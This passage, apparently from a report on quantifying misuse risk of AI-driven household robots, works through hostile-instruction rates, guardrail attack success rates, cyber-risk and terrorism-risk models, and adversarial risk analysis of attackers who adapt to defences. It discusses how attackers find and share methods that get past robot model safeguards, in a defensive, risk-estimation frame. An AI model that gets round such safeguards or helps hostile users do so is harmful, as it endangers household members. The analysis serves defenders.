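| Hostile share | Chance | Average hostile events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 25% | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 57 |
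| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 571 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 25% | 5,707 |

The highest band accounts for 90% of the expected harm. The fleet would have fewer hostile events than the mean three times out of four. An insurer who set premiums from the median would collect too little half the time, and would lose heavily if the share fell in the highest band. Insuring more of the same robots would not help, because the unknown share affects all of them at once.

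The middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 2 hostile events a year to about 9,200. Hostile use has about a 58% chance of causing more events than ordinary use.

The expected number of hostile events depends mostly on the top of the range for the hostile share. Lowering the bottom from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million reduces it only from 1,585 to 1,268, while lowering the top from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 reduces it from 1,585 to 211. A share of 1 in 100 would mean 73 hostile instructions per robot each year, or one every five days in the average home, which seems far too many. An estimator should therefore spend more effort justifying the highest plausible share than the most likely one.

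The other inputs are uncertain too, and estimators usually combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the inputs are independent, the mean number of hostile events is the product of the mean inputs, and estimators need the simulation only for the spread.

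Correlation between inputs changes the mean as well. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the hostile share is 1 in 1,000 and attacks succeed 35% of the time. In the other, the share is 1 in 100,000 and attacks succeed 5% of the time. Multiplying the average share by the average success rate gives 737 hostile events a year, but the true average of the two cases is 1,279. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, functions that describe how several uncertain quantities vary together, as a tool for this problem. But a copula must itself be estimated, and nobody has data on how the hostile share and the success rate of attacks on home robots are related.

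### Which input to measure next

One way to choose is to vary each input across its plausible range while holding the others at their values in the fleet example. The range for hazard success comes from the best and worst guardrail results with GPT-4o. The ranges for ordinary use run from a tenth to ten times the original value.

| Input | Range | Total harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile share | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 74 to 14,700 |
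| Hazard success rate | 5.8% to 47.7% | 115 to 421 |
| Cooperative harm rate | 0.5 to 50 per million | 186 to 544 |
| Careless harm rate | 50 to 5,000 per million | 186 to 547 |
| Careless share | 0.1% to 10% | 186 to 544 |

The hostile share affects the total far more than any other term in the table. More attack tests would narrow the estimate of the hazard success rate, but they can't change the total by more than a few hundred events.

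How precise the measurement must be depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator allows this fleet 500 harmful events a year. Ordinary use accounts for 73, leaving 427 for hostile use, so the hostile share must stay below about 1 in 3,400. Under the zero-failure bound, reviewers could support the claim that the share is below this limit by reading about 10,300 randomly chosen instructions from the fleet's logs and finding no hostile ones. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 86 hours.

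A clean sample would also lower the expected harm. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the shares that make a clean sample likely, which reduces the expected number of hostile events under the log-uniform range from 1,585 to about 35. If the reviewers found ten hostile instructions instead, the share would be about 1 in 1,000, and the fleet would be well over the regulator's limit.

This works for robots already in use, as long as reviewers can recognise hostile instructions. A pilot before launch is less informative. Fifty homes would produce 10,300 instructions in under eleven days, but if one home in 500 contains a hostile person, there is a 90% chance that the pilot includes no such home. The number of homes in a pilot therefore matters more than the number of instructions.

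### A full model for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, carried out this kind of calculation for nine types of cyberattack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by a state. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

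This has the same form as the hostile term for robots. The paper works through one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminals who get no significant help from AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Input | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
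| Probability of success | 6.4% | no overall range given |
| Damage per success | about $0.8 million | recovery $0.3 to $1.5 million, ransom $50,000 to $400,000 |

The product is about $102 million a year. The 6.4% comes from nine steps, all of which the attacker must complete. Each has a 50% to 90% chance of success if the earlier steps succeeded. If experts overestimate each of the nine probabilities by 5%, their product is about 55% too high.

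The number of attempts was hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues calculated 150 a year from the staff time a group would need, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need to keep going. They settled on 200. The figure of 350 assumes that 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, it would be nearly 550, which is above the range.

The definition of an attempt matters as much for ransomware as it does for robots. One source the paper consulted counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 per criminal by the paper's estimate. Murray and colleagues suspect that such figures include every fraudulent email or scan.

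The $102 million estimate also comes from multiplying most likely values, which can understate the mean, as the median did in the robot example. Applying the paper's formula for the mean of a skewed distribution to the ranges for groups and attempts raises the estimate to roughly $158 million. The paper describes the $102 million as a simple multiplication and uses Monte Carlo simulation for its main results.

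Those results concern how much AI adds to the baseline, which the expert panel was used to estimate. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them. For each input, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They did this for AI systems at several levels of skill on cybersecurity tests, so each expert gave about 50 sets of estimates per round.

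The work was so demanding that the human panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. These simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario for comparison. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

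With the best AI available in late 2025, the simulated experts put annual damage in the ransomware scenario between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion (the 5th and 95th percentiles), a range of about 200 times. The human experts predicted much larger increases from AI, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Their distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile.

The simulated experts' estimates also show how a range can distort a mean. In two scenarios, including espionage, the models estimated that AI available in 2025 would reduce risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to ranges that were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges. Cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its mean even if the most likely value stays the same.

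### Criticisms of the cyber models

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nobody publishes reliable counts of failed attacks, so the estimates of attempts and success rates rest on indirect evidence. The models hold defences constant while attackers improve, and assume that criminals can get past an AI system's safeguards, although Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that they can. Experts estimated uncertainty around average damage, which may leave out rare catastrophic attacks, and the researchers suggest modelling those separately.

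A check of the ransomware baseline against outside data was fairly encouraging. The baseline implies that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling that to the roughly 3,000 people the paper assumes are in the business gives $600 million, compared with $813 million in recorded payments worldwide in 2024. The check is loose because it assumes that everyone in the business earns about the same.

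Experts may find it easier to estimate the chance of one step than the damage for a whole year, and splitting the forecast into steps shows where they disagree. But they could agree on every step and still think the model leaves out something important. Asking them for the annual total as well would show whether the total calculated from the steps matches their overall judgement.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method for modelling AI risk. They note that the nuclear industry's methods assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is difficult for AI systems in open-ended environments. A household robot that accepts any spoken instruction poses the same problem.

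### What a robot version would lack

A robot version could use the same four factors, with hostile people in place of criminal groups and injuries in place of dollars. The probability of success would be the chance that a hostile person reaches the robot, the model accepts the instruction, the robot completes the movement, and someone gets hurt. Simulations measure the two middle steps to some extent, but the first and last would be guesses.

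The biggest gap is in the incident records. Anterola and colleagues note that cybersecurity experts can base their judgements on decades of data about breaches and software flaws, while experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have not happened. They think calibration training, which teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right, is especially important for the second group. Experts on household robots would be closer to that group, because the records on robotaxis and delivery robots mostly describe vandalism by strangers, which is weak evidence about abuse by a relative at home.

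A robot panel would also need an unusual mix of people, because few know both robotics and domestic abuse. Robotics engineers know what the machine can physically do, and people who work with victims of domestic abuse know how often abusers use household technology and how persistent they are.

The cyber model could estimate the number of attempts partly from criminals' finances, since they need a certain income and have limited staff time. Someone who wants to hurt a former partner has no comparable budget, so the same reasoning gives no upper limit on the number of attempts.

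There would also be no worldwide total to check the robot estimate against, as there was for ransom payments. Uncertainty about the hostile share alone makes the top of the robot estimate's range about 4,000 times the bottom. The ransomware model's range spans a factor of about 200, even with all its inputs varying. Manufacturers could narrow the robot range by recording failed attempts to cause harm, as well as injuries, for the first few thousand household robots.

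## Why attackers who adapt break fixed attack rates

The fleet estimate of 146 harmful events a year comes from multiplying 730 hostile instructions by a 20% chance that each one causes harm. It holds only if both numbers stay the same while attackers look for methods that work. US security analysts faced the same problem when they began to quantify terrorism risk, and they argued about it for years.

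### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Analysts working for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, published in 2005 by the US research organisation RAND, defines threat as the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage, and consequence is the type and amount of damage. The product is the expected damage per year. The hostile term for a robot has the same form, with the number of hostile attempts as the threat, the hazard success rate as the vulnerability and severity as the consequence.

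Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that multiplying these three terms fails for attackers who use what they learn to pursue their goals. Multiplying works for earthquakes, because strengthening the buildings in one city does not make an earthquake strike another. Cox objected that the formula leaves out correlations between the terms, that adding up its risks can give a wrong total, and that its scores don't show how to spend a defence budget well. He also considered the numbers subjective and ambiguous.

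If attacks happen more often in the homes where they are more likely to succeed, multiplying the average attempt rate by the average success rate can rank two robots in the wrong order. Suppose homes with model X and homes with model Y each see an average of one hostile attempt a year, and the average success rate is 20% for X and 30% for Y. Multiplying the averages gives 0.2 harmful events per home per year for X and 0.3 for Y, so Y looks more dangerous. But if every attempt on X happens in the half of homes where attacks succeed 40% of the time, and attacks never succeed in the other half, X causes 0.4 events per home. That is more than Y causes if attempts on Y are spread evenly across homes.

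Adding the risks from separate flaws overstates the total when an attacker needs only one of them. If a robot has two flaws, and either would let the same person cause one injury a year, the sum is two injuries a year, though the attacker would cause only one. Fixing one flaw seems to halve the risk but prevents no injuries, because the attacker uses the other.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reached a similar conclusion. An intelligent adversary goes where vulnerability and consequences are high, so the probability of attack changes whenever the defender strengthens a target. The review concluded that risk is some function of the probability of attack, vulnerability and consequences, but not their simple product, and that an analyst has to estimate their joint probability. A robot developer who lowers the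 hazard success rate may also change how many people attack and what they try.

### When attackers react to the estimate

Publishing an estimate can change the attacks it describes. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. One attacker avoids the top two because he expects the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two because he expects them to fail. He picks the middle one, so the two attacks ranked most likely have a probability of zero. Another attacker doesn't know what will work and copies whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. That attack then happens because it was ranked first, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

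A safety report that lists a robot's hazard success rate for each kind of harm could have either effect. Someone estimating the risk cannot tell which without knowing how attackers use the report.

Attackers also choose when to act. Brown and Cox point out that the probability of success "given that an attack occurs" depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose an attack with a home robot would succeed 10% of the time on nine days out of ten, and 90% of the time on the tenth, when the victim is alone. Someone who attacks every day succeeds 18% of the time, which is also the rate that testing at random times would give. Someone who waits for the tenth day succeeds 90% of the time, but attacks a tenth as often and so causes half as many harmful events. But if the household takes away an attacker's access after one attempt, the patient attacker is five times as likely to succeed.

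### Two targets and one budget

Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and that either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target. Neither option changes the chance of success.

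A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should guard only B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he attacks B and succeeds. Otherwise he turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Guarding only B then saves 540,000 expected lives (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the defence saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The expected deaths follow from the same figures:

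| Defence | Attacker learns nothing in advance | Attacker learns whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Guard B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Guard both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who guarded only B would expect 60,000 deaths but face 180,000. The attacker can cause this error without seeing the estimate or the defences, as long as he knows something the defender does not.

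Guarding only B is still right if the attacker's research can't change his choice. Brown and Cox give a case in which research moves B's chance of success to 80% or 40% and A's to 35% or 25%, so B remains the better choice whatever he finds. With these numbers, splitting the defence is better only if the attacker has more than a 62.5% chance of learning whether B will work.

In Brown and Cox's figures, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72% when the attacker can research both targets thoroughly. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, because he gives up if neither attack would work, but every attack he makes now succeeds. The figures therefore do not support their further claim that the defender's risk is lowest in this case.

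Someone who wants to misuse a household robot can easily research it first. Anyone who can rent the same model for $499 a month can practice on it in private, and a former partner who once lived with the robot may already know what it refuses.

### Success rates that reverse

Even an accurate record of past attacks can mislead. Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 attacks of two types and then divide it by the skill of the attackers:

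| Attackers | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against type A, which seems four times as likely to succeed. But type B works better for skilled and unskilled attackers alike. Type A has the higher overall rate only because skilled attackers happened to prefer it. If the stronger defences push everyone to type B and the rates hold, the number of successes rises from 615 to about 1,029. (Eleven attacks are thin evidence for the 91%, but the true rate is unlikely to be below about 59%, which is still above 50%.)

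Robot logs could mislead in the same way if technically skilled people prefer one kind of attack and angry relatives prefer another. A developer who can separate the two groups should calculate the hazard success rate for each, and should not assume that a rate will stay the same when different people start using the attack.

### The case for fixed probabilities

Ezell and colleagues (2010), whom Brown and Cox quote, defended the formula, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk", meaning a reasonable first approximation. In their view, every probability depends on what the analyst knows, so the probability of an attack is the same kind of probability as that of a flood. RAND's defense of risk estimates was practical. Ideally, a government would spend money where it reduces risk the most, but the data and methods for that didn't exist. RAND considered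 spending in proportion to risk the next best approach, since places at higher risk probably have more opportunities to reduce it.

An earlier draft of a Council report on bioterrorism argued that the probability of an attacker's choice should be an output of the analysis, not an input. DHS (2008) replied that its intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. It added that a simpler method, run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. However, both methods could be wrong about attackers even where they agree.

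DHS also criticised the draft's alternative, in which the attacker always picks the most damaging option. A biological attack has many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and even the US government could not always predict the outcome after a decade of modelling. DHS argued that a realistic model would need data on the damage attackers expect to cause, but nobody had that data.

This objection is weaker for robots. Someone planning a biological attack gets little feedback until the end, while someone giving orders to a household robot sees within a minute whether it obeys. After a few dozen tries, the attacker may have a fairly accurate idea of what works. The objection does hold for people who act in anger and try only once, without preparation.

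Ezell later repeated the argument that analysts take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack. How far this applies to robots depends on the attacker. Specialists in domestic abuse could improve an estimate of the threat at home, but no expert can allow for a flaw in the robot that only the attacker has found.

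Even a well-informed probability applies only to the defences the experts had in mind. If an expert expects 730 hostile attempts a year against a robot with one guardrail, that estimate doesn't cover a robot with a better guardrail. Anyone who uses 730 for both robots to compare the guardrails is assuming that attackers won't react to the better one, whatever the expert believed.

Brown and Cox's reply also warns about tests of accuracy. In a US military project to forecast political crises, a naive model came close to the targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision using little more than the previous period's events and facts such as population size. A model that only repeats the previous period's events misses the start and end of every conflict. A fixed attack rate can likewise look accurate for years and still miss an important change in how often attacks happen.

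The Council reported that game-theoretic models, which include the attacker's choices, were not yet realistically complex and that their assumptions were open to question. Some of the experts it cited accepted ordinary probabilities for narrow enough scenarios. But the Council found that fixed rates overstate the value of a defence if attackers switch to another target, and understate it if the defence makes attackers give up.

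### What adaptation does to the thousand-robot fleet

The fixed-mix estimate for the fleet can fail through concentration, entry or sharing. Concentration means that attackers converge on whatever works best. Suppose a hostile person could try to cause ten kinds of harm, and one kind succeeds 60% of the time while the other nine average about 16%, for an overall average of 20%. The fixed mix assumes that attackers spread their attempts evenly, so 730 attempts produce 146 harmful events. If all the attackers choose the kind that succeeds most often, the same number of attempts produces 438. With the 73 events from ordinary use, the total is 511 instead of 219, which is above the regulator's limit of 500 in the earlier example.

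The value of each repair also changes when attackers concentrate on the weakest kind of harm. Suppose the weakest kind succeeds 60% of the time, the second weakest succeeds 40% of the time, and an update could lower any one kind to 5%. Under the fixed mix, repairing the 40% kind would prevent about 26 events a year, but it would prevent none if all attackers used the 60% kind. Repairing the 60% kind would prevent about 40 events a year under the fixed mix, but 146 if all attackers had been using it and then moved to the 40% kind.

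Not every attacker will find the weakest point. If a quarter of hostile attempts come from people who know it and the rest are spread evenly, the fleet has 219 hostile events. Some of an attacker's choices also seem to matter less than others. In published tests by Wang and colleagues, an attacker who knew the best method to use on an unguarded robot would have succeeded only about 15% more often than average. Attackers who concentrate on the weakest point would be a bigger problem if kinds of harm differed greatly.

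Testers therefore need to report the highest success rate as well as the average. But the highest rate in a small test tends to overstate the true rate. If attacks truly succeed 20% of the time for each of ten kinds of harm, and testers try each kind 30 times, the highest observed rate will typically be a little over 30%. Repeating the test on the kind of harm with the highest observed rate removes most of this error.

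Attackers may also care more about severity than success. Suppose the kind of harm that attackers achieve in 60% of attempts causes minor injuries, and another kind that they achieve in 10% of attempts causes critical injuries. If every attacker chose the second kind, the fleet would have 73 hostile events instead of 438, but about 33 times as much harm under the US injury weights.

Entry means that success draws in new attackers. If ten times as many hostile attempts follow the news that an attack works, the fleet faces 7,300 attempts and, at 60%, 4,380 harmful events:

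| Assumption | Hostile attempts a year | Success rate | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix | 730 | 20% | 146 |
| Attackers choose the weakest point | 730 | 60% | 438 |
| Ten times as many attackers follow | 7,300 | 60% | 4,380 |

Access to the robots limits how many new attackers can enter. If one home in 500 contains a hostile person, as in an earlier example, the fleet's homes contain two, and each would have to try ten times a day all year to reach 7,300 attempts. A tenfold rise is therefore unlikely unless strangers can reach the robots in public places or through a network.

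Attackers can also leave. If a new guardrail halves the success rate and half the attackers lose interest, hostile events fall from 146 to about 37, rather than the 73 expected with a fixed mix of users.

When attackers share methods, one found on a single robot works on every other robot of the same model, since they run the same software. Suppose each hostile attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of uncovering a method that always works, and that all attackers learn of it at once. With 730 attempts a year against the thousand-robot fleet, there is about a 52% chance that someone finds such a method within a year. A fleet of 100,000 robots faces 73,000 attempts a year, so attackers find one after five days on average.

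Risk per robot therefore grows with the size of the fleet, and an estimate that uses a fixed hazard success rate misses this growth. The problem also appears sooner as more robots are sold, so a pilot with a few hundred robots may pass without incident and not reveal it. If the manufacturer of the 100,000 robots needs 30 days to distribute a repair, attackers cause 6,000 harmful events in that time, compared with 1,200 at the usual 20% success rate.

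### Car thefts after a method spread online

Thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars are a well-documented example of a jump in an attack rate. Only 26% of the two makers' 2015 model lines had an electronic immobiliser as standard, compared with 96% for other makers, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses US insurance claims. Despite this weakness, owners of these cars made theft claims about as often as other owners before 2020.

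Theft claims for Hyundai and Kia cars began to rise in mid-2020, and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) attributes part of the increase to social media videos that showed how to steal the cars. HLDI (2021) estimated that theft claims were more than 30 times as frequent in 2021 as in 2019 in Wisconsin, and more than 10 times as frequent in Colorado. Nationally, the rate in the second half of 2023 was over 11 times that of early 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. An insurer that had set Wisconsin premiums from the 2019 rate would have collected about a thirtieth of what the thefts cost in 2021.

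The cars had not become easier to steal, so an engineering test in 2019 would have found the same vulnerability as one in 2021. But more people knew about the weakness and wanted to use it. The overall figures did not show this change. Across all manufacturers, claims stayed below three per 1,000 insured vehicle years in every month from 2019 to 2024, while the rate for some groups of affected cars exceeded 37. A single figure for hostile use of all household robots could hide a similar jump in one model.

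Hyundai and Kia began distributing an anti-theft software update in February 2023. Cars with the update had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without it, but 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves damaged them in failed attempts. If theft and vandalism claims had been equally common without the update, the total number of claims would have been slightly higher with it, though their total cost may well have been lower. An estimate that counted only thefts would have overstated the benefit.

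The decline was larger than the update alone can explain. About 40% of eligible cars had the update by December 2024, according to IIHS's *Camaro ZL1 tops chart of most-stolen vehicles*. If thieves had otherwise behaved as before, a 46% reduction on 40% of cars would have cut claims by about 18%. HLDI found that claims had fallen by 71% for Hyundai and 68% for Kia since their peak in mid-2023. The gap suggests that the update and greater public awareness also deterred thieves from cars without the update. The thefts may also have become less fashionable.

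The rate did not return to its old level. In December 2024, eligible Hyundais and Kias still had 10 to 11 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, compared with fewer than two for all makers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the two makers' cars made up 21% of US vehicle thefts in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2025.

These thefts make the tenfold rise in the fleet example look less extreme, at least for robots that strangers can reach. Cars are parked on the street, and thieves gain a vehicle or a thrill. A robot behind a locked door gives attackers less opportunity, unless it has a flaw that people could exploit over the internet. However, a manufacturer that updates its robots remotely could probably update more than 40% of them in far less than two years.

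### When a fixed rate is good enough

A fixed attack rate works best when attackers have nothing left to learn. Anyone can throw an egg at a robotaxi, and it nearly always hits, so the success rate can hardly rise. Vandals have no better method to discover, and those who act on impulse pick whichever vehicle passes. Only the number of vandals can change, so a long, stable record of incidents is a fair basis for next year's estimate.

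An analyst can use simple counts to check whether an attack rate is stable. If a city's delivery robots suffer an average of 12 independent acts of vandalism a month, the count should fall between 6 and 19 in about 19 months out of 20. A count of 25 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand months, so it should prompt a new estimate. Repeat offenders make the counts more erratic, and the analyst should then count people as well as incidents.

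A stable attack success rate is weaker evidence when it is low because the robot resists attack. A robot that refuses nearly every hostile instruction may have a clean record because it is secure, or because nobody has yet found an instruction it accepts. Theft numbers for Hyundais and Kias were also unremarkable before 2020.

The length of the period covered also matters, because an insurer who can change premiums every month loses less from a jump in attacks than one who has fixed them for three years. A fixed attack rate describes the present better than it predicts the effect of a new defence, because the defence gives attackers a reason to change what they do.

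## Modelling attackers who respond to defences

A manufacturer deciding whether to improve its robot's defences needs to know how much harm the improvement would prevent. Assuming a fixed attack rate gives a poor estimate because attackers change their plans in response to defences. Two methods account for this and still produce an expected number of harmful events. Adversarial risk analysis simulates what attackers would choose to do against each defence. The uplift model estimates how long attackers would have to work to get past the safeguards, and how many would give up first.

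### Simulating the attacker's choice

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, combined statistical risk analysis with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The analyst takes one side, normally the defender's, and treats the attacker's decision as an unknown to forecast. For a household robot, the method comes down to five steps:

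1. List the defences the developer could choose and the kinds of harm an attacker could try to cause.
2. Give a range for everything unknown about the attacker: how much he wants each kind of harm, what an attempt costs him, and how likely he thinks it is to succeed.
3. Draw one value from each range to create one imaginary attacker, and calculate his best choice against a given defence.
4. Repeat the draw thousands of times and count how many imaginary attackers choose each kind of harm or decide not to attack.
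5. Multiply these shares by the expected number of attackers and the robot's hazard success rates and severities. Do the same for every other defence and compare the totals.

The best choice in step 3 is the option with the highest value of

believed chance of success × value of success to the attacker − cost of trying

The model predicts what an attacker will try from his beliefs about the robot, and estimates how often he will succeed from the developer's tests. Someone who wrongly thinks a robot is easy to misuse will attack often and fail often.

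Wang and Neil (2021), in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, use a small case about a computer system. An attack succeeds 80% of the time if the owner has not defended the system and 20% of the time if she has. Attacking costs the attacker 100 units and success earns him 200. He expects to gain 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60 against the undefended system, so he attacks it. He expects to lose 60 against the defended one, so he doesn't attack. The defence costs the owner 100 and a successful attack costs her 200. She therefore loses 100 if she defends and 0.8 × 200 = 160 on average if she doesn't, so defending saves her 60. An analyst who assumed the attacker would attack once whether or not she defended would have estimated the saving at only 20.

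Wang and Neil assume that the attacker's aims are known. Suppose instead that success could be worth anything from 100 to 300 to him, with every value equally likely. He attacks the undefended system only if success is worth more than 125, which has a probability of 87.5%, and he still never attacks the defended one. The expected saving falls from 60 to 40.

### Closing the weakest point

Suppose the robot with ten kinds of harm and an average hazard success rate of 20% now faces attackers who choose which harm to attempt. Attempts to start a fire succeed 60% of the time, attempts to poison someone 50%, and attempts at each of the other eight harms about 11%. An attacker who knows these rates, and finds every attempt equally easy to make, will choose poisoning over fire only if he wants it more than 1.2 times as much (60 ÷ 50). If 30% of attackers in the simulation choose poisoning, 70% choose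 fire, and nobody wants any other harm enough to accept an 11% chance of success, the average success rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%, or 57%.

If the developer completely closes the route to fire, everyone who wanted a fire switches to poisoning and the average falls to 50%. With a fixed mix, the predicted fall would have been from 20% to 14%, a reduction of 30%, compared with only 12% when attackers choose. The table applies these rates to the fleet's 730 hostile attempts a year.

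| Repairs | Fixed mix: success rate | Fixed mix: harmful events | Attackers choose: success rate | Attackers choose: harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 146 | 57% | 416 |
| Fire closed | 14% | 102 | 50% | 365 |
| Fire and poisoning closed | 9% | 66 | 11% | 82 |

Repairing the fire vulnerability alone prevents 51 events, and then repairing the poisoning vulnerability prevents another 283. Under the fixed mix, however, the fire repair looks more valuable. A developer with the budget for one repair should therefore identify the next weakest point before expecting much from that repair.

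The 12% figure assumes that everyone who can no longer start a fire turns to poisoning instead. If a third of them gave up, attempts would fall to about 560 and harmful events to 280, which is 33% fewer than before the repair. The fixed mix would then have slightly underestimated the benefit. So the simulation has to let people choose not to attack, and the developer needs some evidence of how many would.

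### Beliefs instead of an equilibrium

The standard solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. To find one, the analyst normally has to know both sides' aims and beliefs, and assume that each side knows the other's. A manufacturer doesn't know what an abusive former partner wants, and *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) points out that a defender cannot ask the attacker. Adversarial risk analysis needs only the defender's own beliefs, including her uncertainty about the attacker.

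In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) also object that game models generally assume the most damaging attack and so recommend expensive protection, though many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating. They add that people often don't behave as game theory predicts, and that a game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them. They concede that none of these criticisms is decisive.

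In a Bayesian game, the defender can be unsure which type of attacker she faces. Banks and colleagues show that such a game and adversarial risk analysis recommend the same defence when the attacker sees the defence before he acts. Household robots fit that case fairly well, since an attacker can give an instruction and find out whether the robot refuses it. Adversarial risk analysis still gives the developer a procedure for turning vague beliefs about attackers into probabilities. The two approaches can recommend different defences when attackers act without knowing the defences, for example if the manufacturer secretly monitors some robots.

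### When the model of the attacker is wrong

Not every attacker calculates, so Banks and colleagues let the analyst mix several kinds of reasoning and give each a probability. Suppose half of the attempts on the fleet come from angry people who spread their attempts evenly over the ten kinds of harm, and half from people who choose between fire and poisoning as before. The average success rate is about 39%, and closing off fire lowers it to 32%. This is a 17% reduction, compared with 30% for the fixed mix and 12% when all attackers choose.

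The mixture may be wrong. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) tests defences tuned to one kind of imperfect attacker against other kinds, including attackers who settle for any option close to the best and attackers who reason only one step ahead. A robot developer could similarly run the simulation with several models of the attacker and prefer a repair that helps under all of them.

Records of past attempts can correct the starting beliefs. For attackers who follow habits, Banks and colleagues give a simple formula:

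predicted share of a choice = (prior weight + times observed) ÷ (total prior weight + total attempts observed)

If the developer gives the 70/30 guess the weight of ten observed attempts, fire starts with 7 and poisoning with 3. If the developer then logs 20 attempts, 12 of them at poisoning, the predicted share for poisoning rises from 30% to (3 + 12) ÷ (10 + 20), or 50%. The formula assumes that attackers will go on as before, but a repair gives them a reason to change, so the developer should restart the count after one. Learning from an opponent over repeated encounters was still an open problem when Banks and colleagues wrote, but Wang and Neil's framework updates its model as new attacks come in.

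### Where analysts have used it

Researchers have continued to apply adversarial risk analysis since 2025, but mostly to problems far from household robots. Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua apply it to a disinformation war and devote much of their paper to the amount of computation it requires, because the usual procedure must simulate the attacker's problem before it can optimise the defender's. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a convoy must choose a route through a city while an opponent tries to make its journey harder. The convoy benefits from using the method when it is unsure what type of opponent it faces. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) uses a related approach, in which the defender averages over attackers' possible beliefs about the number and location of protections.

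*A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) includes the closest application to robots, an illustration about automated driving. Its simulated attackers choose which organisation's system to attack as well as how. This choice matters for robots because people who find one manufacturer's robot difficult to misuse may turn to a competitor's. The first manufacturer's estimate of its own risk would then fall by more than a regulator's estimate for both brands.

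The same framework treats a defence's success as a curve that depends on the strength of the attack. In one image-recognition example, an attack of a given strength causes errors about 13% of the time without a defence and about 7% with one. A robot's hazard success rate is likewise a single point on a curve, and a developer can learn little from it about what happens when attackers put in more effort.

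### Measuring the time it takes to get past safeguards

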